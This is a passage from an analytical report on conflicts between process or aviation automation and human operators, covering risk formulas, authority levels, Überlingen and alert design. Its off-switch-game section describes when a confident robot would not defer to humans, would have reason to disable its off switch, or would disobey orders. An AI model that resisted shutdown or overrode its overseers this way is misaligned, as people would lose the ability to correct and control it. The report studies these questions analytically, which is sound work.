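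Wen claims to prove mathematically that the strength of an attack equals the action difference between the operator and the controller. This follows directly from the assumption that the simulated operator does exactly what the controller would have done without the attack, so only the attack can make their actions differ. A real operator might do nothing or mistake the attack for a broken sensor.

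The thesis proposes that operators use the risk to tell an attack from a fault. When the risk exceeds half of its maximum, they would assume an attack and respond accordingly. In the example of false coolant commands, the risk exceeded this threshold 258 seconds after the attack began.

But a badly broken sensor can also cause a large deviation, so the deviation isn't in itself evidence of an attack. To judge which is more likely, operators would also need to know how common each cause is and how often each produces such a deviation. Wen describes sensor faults as the more common cause, which should count against assuming an attack.

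Two simulations of the separator in the thesis provide an unintended test of the rule. Wen draws false readings from the same triangular distribution, with the values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, to represent a sensor fault in the first and an attack in the second. The rule correctly identifies the attack, because its risk of about 1.52 is above the half-way line of 1.34. But the thesis also reports a risk of 1.52 at a moment in the first simulation when the causes were a sensor fault and a programming error, so the rule would wrongly classify that as an attack too. Operators might then disconnect the plant's network, which Wen regards as itself a mishap.

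### False alarms

A limit of one standard deviation is very strict. If the difference between two healthy readings is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, it will fall outside ±σ about 32% of the time. A monitor that checked once a second would then flag about 19 conflicts a minute when nothing was wrong, if the errors were independent from one second to the next.

The rate is higher if both readings contain independent noise of size σ, because the standard deviation of their difference is then √2 × σ, or about 1.41σ. About 48% of fault-free differences then fall outside the limit.

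Wen acknowledges that the limit may be too strict but sees its sensitivity as an advantage because it could help predict conflicts. However, operators learn to ignore alarms that usually mean nothing, as in Wen's example of how an interpretation conflict can start. On Wen's assumption, a limit of 3σ would flag only about 0.3% of differences, or roughly one every six minutes. The warning would also come later. In the sand episode, the difference grew by about half a millimetre per second, so it would have taken about 59 seconds to reach 3 centimetres, compared with 20 seconds to reach 1 centimetre.

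What σ describes also matters a great deal. Wen takes it from the normal fluctuation of the process, but two accurate gauges on the same tank agree however much their readings fluctuate. A better limit would come from the errors of the gauges and of the people reading them.

### Four versions of the risk formula

All versions multiply probability by severity, but they calculate the two in different ways:

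| Version | Probability | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis, sensor faults | Rescaled normal distribution | 1 − (1 − P)^(1/10) |
| Thesis, cyberattacks | Inverse beta function of the deviation from the normal setting, as a share of its possible range | Square of the deviation |
| Thesis, interpretation conflicts | Inverse beta function of d/d_max | d/d₀ up to d₀, then the exponential of the nth root of d − d₀ |
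| *Alert of the Second Decision-maker* | Inverse beta function of P | e^d − 1 |

In the third version, d_max is the largest possible distance and d₀ is the distance at which the probability is 0.5.

The formula in the last row gives different severities for the same conflict depending on the units used. If two readings of the oil level differ by 10 centimetres, d is 0.1 in metres and the severity is 0.105. In centimetres, d is 10 and the severity is about 22,000. Dividing d by a reference value would solve this, but the formula doesn't include that step. When several quantities are combined into one distance, the choice of units also determines which of them matters most.

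The thesis doesn't use e^d − 1, and its own formulas handle units better. Its formula for sensor faults compares the difference with σ, so the units cancel. Its formula for cyberattacks squares a temperature, but the threshold is half the maximum risk, which changes with the units.

The probability formula in the last row can't be right as printed, because P appears on both sides and d doesn't affect P below the maximum distance. With the parameters the thesis uses for interpretation conflicts, the equation would hold only if P were 0 or 1. Wen probably meant d/d_max, as in the thesis.

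Even with that correction, it isn't clear what P is the probability of. In the version for sensor faults, a difference beyond σ is a conflict by definition, yet the probability of a conflict is close to zero just beyond σ. P seems to measure how unusual the difference is. It might be useful as an index, but it isn't an observed frequency.

### Measuring interpretation

Cross-entropy is a flawed measure of disagreement because it isn't zero when two uncertain parties agree. If the automation and the operator both think there is an even chance that the sensor is dirty, the cross-entropy is −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5), or 0.69. Subtracting the automation's own uncertainty, −Σ p_A log p_A, would give the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero exactly when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

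At the other extreme, cross-entropy is infinite if one party is certain of an explanation that the other has ruled out. The thesis instead gives a maximum of 36.04 for a list with one entry. This is the negative logarithm of 2⁻⁵², a very small number used to measure precision in standard computer arithmetic, so the software presumably substituted it for zero. The thesis also divides by the length of the list, which reduces the maximum to 0.36 for 100 entries. Adding explanations that neither party believes would therefore make the same disagreement look smaller.

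Wen works through the separator simulation at 2,001 seconds, when a programming error has just begun. The controller's list contains only one nonzero probability, 0.000064, and the operator's list also contains only one, 0.00014. The probabilities of a complete set of explanations should add up to 1, but neither list does.

The reported distance is 0.000023. Multiplying the controller's 0.000064 by 36.04 and dividing by 100 gives the same figure, which suggests that the two parties had chosen different explanations and that the size of the operator's probability did not affect the distance. The distance is about one fifteen-thousandth of the maximum, yet Wen reports a conflict probability of 0.62.

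That probability depends almost entirely on a parameter called α, which Wen assumes to be 20. With the other parameter set to 1, the formula becomes P = (d/d_max)^(1/α). The distance here is 0.000064 of the maximum, so an α of 1 would give a probability of 0.000064 instead of 0.62. With an α of 20, the probability reaches 0.5 at about a millionth of the maximum distance. Severity also barely depends on the size of the disagreement. If n is 100, the value that reproduces Wen's result, severity is 2.46 at Wen's distance and about 2.69 at the maximum. The risk of 1.52 therefore comes mostly from the chosen parameters.

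### Trying it on people

Wen acknowledges that the human side is hard to measure. The method expresses observations, interpretations and actions through quantities such as oil level, which Wen calls debatable because people don't observe or think in such quantities. Human decision-making remains a black box, and researchers may struggle to agree on how to quantify it. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, also describes human observation as qualitative and imprecise, which fits poorly with treating it as a continuous reading. The thesis calls for empirical studies in several industries.

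No published study appears to have tested the method with real operators. In *A risk-based model for human-artificial intelligence conflict resolution in process systems*, Wen and Khan (2024) move on to ways of resolving conflicts and again apply their model to a two-phase separator.

Other researchers have run the kind of experiment that such a test would need. For actions, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. They compared a group that had only written procedures with a group that had an AI system suggesting exact settings, which participants entered themselves if they agreed. In a set-up like this, the gap between the suggested setting and the one a participant enters would be an action difference recorded from a person. It wouldn't be an action conflict,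 because only the participant sets the controller.

*Shadow operator* (2023) measured time instead of distance. In a simulated air separation plant, an automated operator made mistakes at set moments, and the researchers recorded when the human operator took over. A late takeover left the person with a worse situation to recover from, so the measure is closely related to what happens next. It also needs no assumptions about what the person is thinking. However, it can't distinguish someone who hasn't noticed a mistake from someone who has noticed but is waiting to see whether the automation corrects it.

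Researchers can learn how an operator interprets a situation by asking. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), 150 people taught a virtual robot to solve a number puzzle in 25 steps and had to state their intention at every step. Plant operators could hardly do this during an emergency, but they could in a simulator, where researchers can pause the exercise.

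Researchers could then check whether a high calculated risk comes before late takeovers, wrong diagnoses or spills, and choose the parameters accordingly. They would also need participants with operating experience. The 92 people in *Managing the unexpected* (2025), another study with a simulated formaldehyde plant, had an average age of 25 and were mostly master's students in chemical engineering. An experienced operator may know which gauge tends to stick, and so could disagree with the automation for reasons a student wouldn't have.

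## Who should have the last word when they disagree?

Whether the operator or the automation should have the last word depends on which is more likely to be right, how much time there is to act, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Letting the operator always overrule the automation protects against errors in the automation's world model, but not if the operator has only a second to act, has lost consciousness or has misread the situation.

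### Three positions

The aviation researcher Charles Billings defended the principle of human-centred automation, under which the human always has final authority over the machine. In *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) argue that power plants still need people to deal with events the designers did not foresee, to act as the last line of defence when automation fails, and to take part in decisions with very serious consequences. Wen argues that AI makes no value judgements, so its commands should not take priority over a human's.

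The opposite position is that the machine should decide when the operator can't. William Rouse, who helped develop the idea of automation that adapts to its user, pointed out that people have the least attention to spare for instructing a machine when they most need its help. A machine that must wait for instructions could therefore fail to help in the emergencies it is meant for.

A third position is that authority should shift with the situation. The engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki is its best-known advocate. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, uses a ten-level scale by Thomas Sheridan to show where the positions divide. These are the middle levels:

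| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human |

In Inagaki's view, the human keeps final authority up to level 5 of automation and loses it from level 6. The difference is that when the operator doesn't respond, the computer takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Much of the dispute is therefore about operators who don't respond rather than those who actively disagree.

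Waiting for approval takes time. Inagaki and two colleagues simulated part of an emergency procedure for a nuclear reactor with a ruptured steam generator tube, comparing automation levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time, and level 7 put the least mental load on the operator. Laboratory experiments that Inagaki reviews gave mixed results on whether the person or the computer should decide when to switch on the automation. In one, people managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves. In others, leaving the decision to the computer seemed to work better when workload changed abruptly, and tired people often failed to switch on automation that they should have used.

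### An engine failure during take-off

Inagaki's main argument concerns a pilot whose engine fails as the aircraft accelerates along the runway. The pilot must either abandon the take-off or continue and come back for an emergency landing. Under the standard rule, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is still below a speed called V1, and otherwise continue. The crew calculate V1 beforehand from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions.

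The rule is simple, but the pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to slow the aircraft. If V1 is 140 knots, the aircraft is covering 72 metres a second, so a pilot who hesitates for two seconds before braking uses nearly 150 metres of runway.

In Inagaki's model, the engine alert may be false. The pilot may understand the situation correctly, misunderstand it, or be unable to decide whether the alert is real. Wrong and late decisions have costs that vary with the circumstances. Inagaki calculates the expected loss, given that an alert has occurred, for a human decision and for an automatic one. The result depends on speed:

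- Far below V1, the pilot should decide.
- Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate.
- In between, the better choice depends on the situation.

This makes sense because a pilot who pauses to check a doubtful alert at low speed can still stop comfortably, while the same pause close to V1 may use up the remaining chance to stop.

Inagaki also found that the pilot could keep authority throughout only if the cockpit display changed. The pilot should stop if an "Engine failure" message appears before V1 and continue if it appears after, so the pilot has to interpret the message under pressure. A display showing "Go" or "Abort" would remove that step. But in an experiment by Inagaki and others, a better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority did.

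The proof shows that, under the model's assumptions, neither always leaving the decision to the human nor always leaving it to the automation is best. To choose the speed at which to hand over the decision, an airline would still need good estimates of how often real pilots hesitate and how often the sensors are wrong.

Shifting authority also requires a rule for when to shift it, and that rule can fail. The computer has to infer that the pilot is unable to decide from something it can measure, such as speed or the absence of a response. Inagaki recognises that the handover may surprise an operator who thinks one condition holds when the computer detects a slightly different one. Sharing authority flexibly therefore gives the operator one more thing to keep track of. Switching control too often can also make performance worse.

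### Should a car warn its driver or act?

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, apply similar reasoning to driving. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind does nothing. The computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. For automatic braking to prevent a crash, the computer must recognise both the danger and the driver's failure to respond:

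P(crash prevented) = P(danger recognised) × P(inaction recognised)

A warning has a third factor, the probability that the driver responds properly. Because this probability can't exceed 1, a warning can never prevent more crashes than automatic braking in this model.

False alarms complicate the choice. Suppose a computer checks a million moments of driving, ten of which contain a danger that the driver is ignoring. It recognises 95% of dangers and 99% of failures to respond, and it mistakes one safe moment in 10,000 for a dangerous one. Seven drivers in ten respond to a warning in time. With these invented figures, the results are:

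| | Warning | Automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented, out of 10 | 6.6 | 9.4 |
| False interventions | 99 warnings | 99 emergency stops |

Automatic braking prevents about three more crashes but also causes 99 emergency stops on a clear road, any of which could lead to a collision from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge that false braking is more serious than a false warning. However, their model compares the two separately in safe and dangerous situations and leaves out how often each situation occurs. This matters a great deal because safe moments vastly outnumber dangerous ones.

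They also consider a driver who starts to change lanes while a faster car is approaching from behind. With what they call hard protection, the computer temporarily ignores the driver's steering. With soft protection, it makes the steering wheel stiffer, but the driver can still turn it. Hard protection prevents more crashes if the computer is right, but blocks a safe lane change if the computer is wrong.

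In driving simulator experiments by Inagaki and colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, even though the computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine doing what they have failed to do, but be reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. Soft protection seems a good compromise because a driver who hasn't seen the other car will probably notice the resistance and abandon the lane change, while one with a reason to continue can do so with deliberate effort.

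### Pulling up before the ground

The case for letting a machine take over is clearest in fighter aircraft. Their pilots fly fast near the ground, and a hard turn can drain blood from the brain and make them pass out. Inagaki describes a system that predicts a collision with the terrain and warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot pulls up hard, the system does nothing more, but if the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control and flies the aircraft away from the ground.

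In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with a system that automatically steers the aircraft away from the ground when a crash is imminent. It credits the system with saving several pilots, including some who had passed out. A conscious pilot who disagrees can cancel the manoeuvre.

This system has three advantages that other automation often lacks. It is designed to avoid the ground, which the pilot almost always wants too, so a goal conflict is unlikely. It intervenes only at the last moment, when the pilot is unlikely to still be planning to pull up. Unlike MCAS on the 737 MAX, it gives way to a pilot who is flying the recovery.

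Automation can also complete an action that the operator has started. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, received a warning of high ground and immediately tried to climb, but they forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended during the descent. The aircraft crashed. Inagaki believes that retracting the brakes automatically when the pilot applied maximum thrust could have prevented the crash. The automation would have overridden an earlier command in order to carry out the latest one, since it is hard to imagine why a pilot would want both.

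### Überlingen

The collision over Überlingen shows what can happen when nobody has clearly settled whose instruction comes first. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft.

Each aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots how to avoid them. The two units coordinate, so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. These instructions are called resolution advisories. TCAS can't move the controls itself. The official account, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, gives the sequence:

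| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | Pilot begins to descend, and TCAS issues "climb" | TCAS issues "descend" |
| 34 | | Pilot begins to descend |
| 33 | Copilot points out the TCAS advisory | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledge it | |
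| 22 | | TCAS issues "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew report their TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | Aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's crew had noticed that TCAS and the controller were giving opposite instructions. When the copilot said that TCAS was advising a climb, the instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the control column, then pushed it forward again after the controller repeated the instruction to descend. The copilot had no official role on the flight, which may have made it harder to insist.

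The controller had less accurate information than TCAS. He told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead and to their right, when it was on their left. He had also noticed the danger too late to guarantee the required separation.

The Boeing and the Tupolev collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. They would probably have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS, or if the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev descended as the controller instructed. The collision therefore doesn't simply show that the machine should have the last word. Neither crew could know which instruction the other was following, so having a rule was more important here than leaving each crew free to judge for itself.

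BFU found that the regulations and instructions on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to its report, as quoted by FlightGlobal, the system's philosophy is that pilots' only permissible response to a resolution advisory is to follow it. Under US rules, pilots were already supposed to do so if a controller disagreed, but the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did not address such conflicts, according to Albright (2012) in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*. Two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people had nearly collided in similar circumstances in January 2001.

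After Überlingen, ICAO changed its procedures so that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The pilots still fly the manoeuvre, but they no longer have to choose between the two instructions.

### The off-switch game

An automated system could also decide when to defer to its operator. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would have reason to defer.

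In the game, a robot can take an action that has value U for a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain about U. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off is worth 0. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the uncertainty as a move by Nature, which draws U before the game begins and reveals it only to the human.

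Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Its options have these expected values:

- Acting immediately: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to a human who always judges correctly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human allows the action only if it is good. If the human instead makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e, or 6 − 14e. That is better than switching off as long as e is below about 0.43.

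A more confident robot has less reason to defer:

| Probability that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is best if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10e | Never |

A robot that is certain that its action has a value of +10 gains nothing by deferring to a human, even one who judges perfectly, and deferring lowers the expected value if the human ever makes mistakes.

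Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises as U increases. C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term is what the robot gains because the human tends to allow better actions more often. The second is what it would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. If the robot is certain, σ is zero and only the loss remains.

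### What the game implies for a fixed model

A rule-bound system behaves like the robot in the last row of the table, which has no uncertainty. Its rules don't include an estimate of how likely its world model is to be wrong, so it can't learn anything from an operator who overrules it. The operator can override it only where its designers have provided a way to do so.

The designers are not certain, however, and they can do the calculation in advance. To decide whether to include an override, they need to estimate how often the rule and the operator will each be wrong when they disagree. Average error rates could mislead them, because the rule and the operator may be least reliable at the same time. For example, a sensor failure that makes the rule wrong may also set off alarms that confuse the operator.

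A robot that knew exactly what people want would still need an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it might lack some fact that the human knows. At Warsaw, the pilots and the A320's designers all wanted the aircraft to stop after landing, but only the pilots could tell that it had landed.

### Objections to deferring

One objection to giving the person the last word is that people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an automated car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler a large red off switch, because the car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

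In the model for adults, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means poorer judgement. If β is 5, the human allows the +10 action about 88% of the time and the −20 action only about 2% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 5.1 in the example, only a little less than the 6 it is worth with a perfect judge.

This may be reasonable for everyday choices, but it fits accidents badly. The people who kept overriding the robot with the low battery had missed the warning, and the crew at Nagoya misunderstood how to leave go-around mode. Such errors don't become rare just because the consequences are serious, and pressure may make them more common.

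Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the objection further in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017). They show that if a person sometimes gives orders that don't serve their own preferences, a robot that works out those preferences can do better than one that obeys every order. But a robot with the wrong model of what the person cares about could do harm by disobeying. They suggest that robots should sometimes disobey but err on the side of obedience. This seems sensible, though it is little help with a rule-bound system, which can't work out anyone's preferences.

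Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible, either. Overconfidence makes a robot hard to correct, but excessive uncertainty makes it ineffective, and the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The game also covers only one decision, and the robot can learn about U only from the human's response. If it could learn about U in another way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

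*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown differently, as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. The machine should neither block the stop nor trigger it, and should otherwise continue its task. This is closer to how engineers design a physical cut-out switch. The stop protects people even if the machine is confidently wrong, but it can't help when the operator is mistaken.

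### Who takes the blame?

It is fair to hold the person with the last word responsible only if they could actually have used that authority. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that it may be unwise to blame an operator who had full authority on paper but too little time to decide and act.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this problem the moral crumple zone. The human operator takes the blame for an accident they had only limited control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

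Albright, a pilot himself, considers it unfair that many Americans blamed the Russian pilots for the Überlingen collision, given the state of the international rules. BFU listed the crew's descent among the immediate causes, but it also blamed the contradictory rules and the management of Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation company, which had for years allowed one controller to work alone at night while the other rested. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide was the most widely criticised party and accepted that it had not been running its controller training and safety management properly.

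In the harder case of the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, although Uber's decisions had contributed to the crash. This fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone quite well, but the driver did have some control, since she could have watched the road. Recognising a moral crumple zone is a reason to look for other responsible people, but it need not excuse the operator entirely.

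Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that many current approaches to AI safety similarly shift responsibility onto front-line developers and the people who use the finished tools. In their view, accidents arise from the whole system, including its organisations and incentives, and may not trace back to a single operator's error. The aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett sees a legal and ethical gap between authority and responsibility in current aviation rules, according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*.

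Before making an operator responsible for overruling a machine, designers and managers should therefore check that the operator can see the disagreement and has the means and time to intervene. If any of these is missing, part of the responsibility belongs to whoever arranged the work that way.

### Could someone else decide?

Wen proposes submitting a conflict promptly to a third party, who should be a human from outside the system. Such a person would not be committed to either side's view and might notice what both had missed. But the third party would have to learn about the disagreement, understand it, make a decision and get it carried out before the damage was done. The time available varies enormously:

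| Conflict | Time available |
|---|---|
| Uber's test car, from predicting the collision to impact | 1.2 seconds |
| Engine failure close to V1 | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Nagoya, while both autopilots were on | 31 seconds |
| Überlingen, from the first contradictory advisory to the collision | 36 seconds |
| Lion Air 610, while MCAS and the captain moved the stabiliser back and forth | More than 5 minutes |
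| Wen's simulated separator, from the alarm to the broken valve | 440 seconds |

The proposal is plausible for the last two cases. A control room supervisor could compare the readings and send someone to look at the tank. The third pilot on the flight from Denpasar did roughly what Wen proposes, but he was already in the cockpit and could see what the crew saw.

A third party further away may only add to the confusion. At Überlingen, the controller's instruction contradicted TCAS. The Boeing's crew did not tell him about their TCAS advisory until 23 seconds after receiving it, 13 seconds before the collision. When a conflict lasts only seconds, a third party can settle it only in advance, by making a rule that everyone knows, as ICAO eventually did for TCAS.

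## Do better displays, explanations or training close the gap?

Better displays, explanations and training can narrow the gap between the operator's assessment of a situation and the automation's, but none reliably closes it. Operators may miss or misread what a machine shows them, and nobody can train them for faults that no one has thought of. If the machine's assessment is wrong, a fully successful explanation makes matters worse by convincing the operator that it is right.

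Pizziol and colleagues allow for missed messages in their Petri nets and note that the machine may have to inform the operator again or in a different way.

Making the message louder may not be enough. In *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, people guided aircraft in a simplified air traffic control task while listening for an alarm they had been told to expect. They missed about 29% of the alarms with one aircraft and about 46% with two, compared with 2% in a control condition. Tiredness may account for part of the increase, since the second aircraft always arrived halfway through, but the miss rate was already high with one.

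### The ironies of automation

The classic account of why operators struggle to step in is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. It appeared four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, when managers, designers and regulators were calling for machines to replace operators and so eliminate human error. Bainbridge argued that this would leave operators with a harder job.

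Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to deal with any fault the designers did not foresee. This work is rare and difficult, and the automation has taken away the everyday work that would have kept the operator in practice. In Bainbridge's words, "a formerly experienced operator may now be an inexperienced one". The operator also has to take over after something has gone wrong, and often has to act before there is time to work out what state the plant is in.

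The operator's job is to watch the automation. People's visual monitoring gets worse after about half an hour, so the operator needs alarms, and someone has to notice if the alarms fail. Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. If the designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, the operator has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She added that boring jobs that carry responsibility are among the worst for motivation.

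In *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), Strauch, a retired NTSB investigator, concludes that the problems Bainbridge described remain, despite the research her paper inspired. He finds them in accidents that have happened since. He also describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected system failures better when controlling the system by hand than when monitoring automation. Accidents can confirm that these problems are real, but they are a poor guide to automation's overall effect on safety, because investigators rarely examine cases where automation prevented an accident.

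The ironies also apply to workload. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, describe "clumsy automation", which makes the easy parts of a job easier and the hard parts harder. A flight management system saves pilots work in level flight, when they have little to do, but they may have to reprogram it while preparing to land. On ships, automation for the open ocean has led owners to cut crews, which leaves fewer people for the difficult work in port.

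### What training can do

Bainbridge suggested that operators sometimes take manual control, or practise in simulators if that was not possible. Some pilots do switch off the autopilot to keep up their flying skills. Such practice probably helps when the automation fails and a pilot has to fly by hand. It is less useful for conflicts like those at Nagoya and near Cairns, where the crews mainly struggled to understand what the automation was doing.

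Training has to change when automation changes the operator's job. Lee and Seppelt give the example of the US Coast Guard's examination for radar operators, in which 75% of the questions tested skills that new equipment had made unnecessary. The equipment let operators track more ships at once, so they needed to understand the collision-avoidance rules and the automation itself better, but the examination gave too little weight to this knowledge.

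Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* says pilots need to know how an autopilot gets its information, what it controls and what its targets are, but not how engineers built it. The paper adds that this knowledge is only a framework. Pilots still have to fill in the current values, which can change at any moment.

How people practise also matters. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2013) tested airline pilots on abnormal events in a flight simulator. The pilots responded well when the events appeared as they had in training, but often had trouble when similar events came up in an unfamiliar context. Varying the exercises should help, but as Bainbridge recognised, an instructor can't simulate an unknown fault.

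### Automation as a team player

Another approach is to ask what people who work together need from each other, and then to demand it of machines. Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues do this in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004). They set out four basic requirements:

- **Agreement:** the parties commit themselves to working together.
- **Mutual predictability:** each can anticipate fairly well what the other will do.
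- **Mutual directability:** each can change what the other is doing as priorities change.
- **Common ground:** they maintain the shared knowledge and assumptions that the work depends on, and repair them when they break down.

The autopilot lacked predictability near Cairns, where the crew did not know which line it would follow. At Nagoya, the problem was directability, because the captain knew which mode the autopilot was in but the crew could not get out of it.

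A rule-bound system can't commit itself to anything, and it can detect a breakdown in common ground only if its designers have given it a test for that. Designers can still make it predictable and easy to redirect. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* lists three similar features for automation that pilots can treat as a teammate: an interface that the pilot directs, transparency, and communication in both directions.

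The requirements can also conflict. Klein and colleagues point out that a machine that adapts to its operator becomes harder to predict, and that people may be reluctant to adjust their way of working to a machine that keeps changing. This is a reason for caution about displays that rearrange themselves to suit the operator.

### Showing what the automation will do next

Pilots often have to respond to an unexpected change before they know its cause. In *Beyond Automation Surprises*, Nikolic and Sarter (2005) observed pilots on simulated flights with disturbances to the flight path. The pilots generally completed the flights successfully, but features of the cockpit feedback delayed their detection of a disturbance, letting it become more serious. They seldom diagnosed the cause, partly because they had gaps in their knowledge and little time.

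A display can help by showing what the aircraft is about to do, so that the pilot doesn't have to work it out from the name of a mode. In *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (1998), Michael Feary and colleagues tested such a display, which described the automation's vertical guidance in terms of the aircraft's behaviour. Airline pilots given special training in the guidance logic did better on a simulated flight than those without it, and those given both the training and the display did better still. No group had the display alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether the display could replace the training.

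Other displays draw attention to changes that have just happened. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019), a study from Cranfield University, tested green borders that appeared around information such as airspeed, altitude or heading after the autopilot changed mode. With the borders, pilots looked at the display more often and for shorter periods, according to a summary by Pupil Labs, which made the eye tracker. This may mean they were monitoring more efficiently, but a pilot can look at a highlighted number without understanding why it has changed.

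In the MD-88 case, such a border would have appeared too late to stop the captain from turning the wheel, though it might have helped the crew notice afterwards that altitude capture was no longer active. A continuous sound would be harder to overlook, but the Cranfield study cites earlier research in which such sounds kept people informed about one task and interfered with their other tasks.

### An alert that takes information away

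The operators who most need a warning may be the least able to notice it. An operator who is perseverating tends to ignore anything that could call their reasoning into question, and may ignore an additional alarm too. The narrowing of attention that accompanies perseveration causes more than 40% of casualties in light-aircraft crashes, according to a French report cited by Tessier and Dehais.

Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, tried removing information instead. They drew on a theory that shifting attention takes three steps: letting go of the current object, moving to a new one and engaging with it. An ordinary alarm offers a new object but doesn't make the person let go of the old one.

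They used the same task as the robot experiment described earlier, in which a low battery sends the robot back to base while the operator is trying to read a target. They assigned 23 people at random to two groups. Twelve had the ordinary screen with its three visual warnings. For the other 11, an additional alert began at the moment of the battery failure:

1. The video picture they had been watching disappeared for one second.
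2. An explanation of the robot's behaviour appeared in its place for three seconds.
3. The video returned with the explanation on top of it for another three seconds.

The robot stood still during the alert. The results were much better with it:

| | Ordinary screen | Interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 | 11 |
| Noticed the low battery | 4 | 11 |
| Let the robot return to base | 4 | 10 |

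The experiment was small, but if the alert had no effect, a split as uneven as the one in the bottom row would occur about 1% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The group with the alert also had lower heart rates.

It is less clear which part of the alert worked. The alert blanked the video for a second, put the explanation where people were already looking, and stopped the robot, which gave them time to read. A third group that saw the same message over uninterrupted video would have shown whether the blanking mattered.

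Only one participant saw the alert and carried on. This person had noticed the low battery and understood why the robot was leaving, but believed there was enough power left and kept trying to read the target for 50 seconds, until the experiment ended. The alert had resolved the conflict over what was happening, but not the disagreement about what to do.

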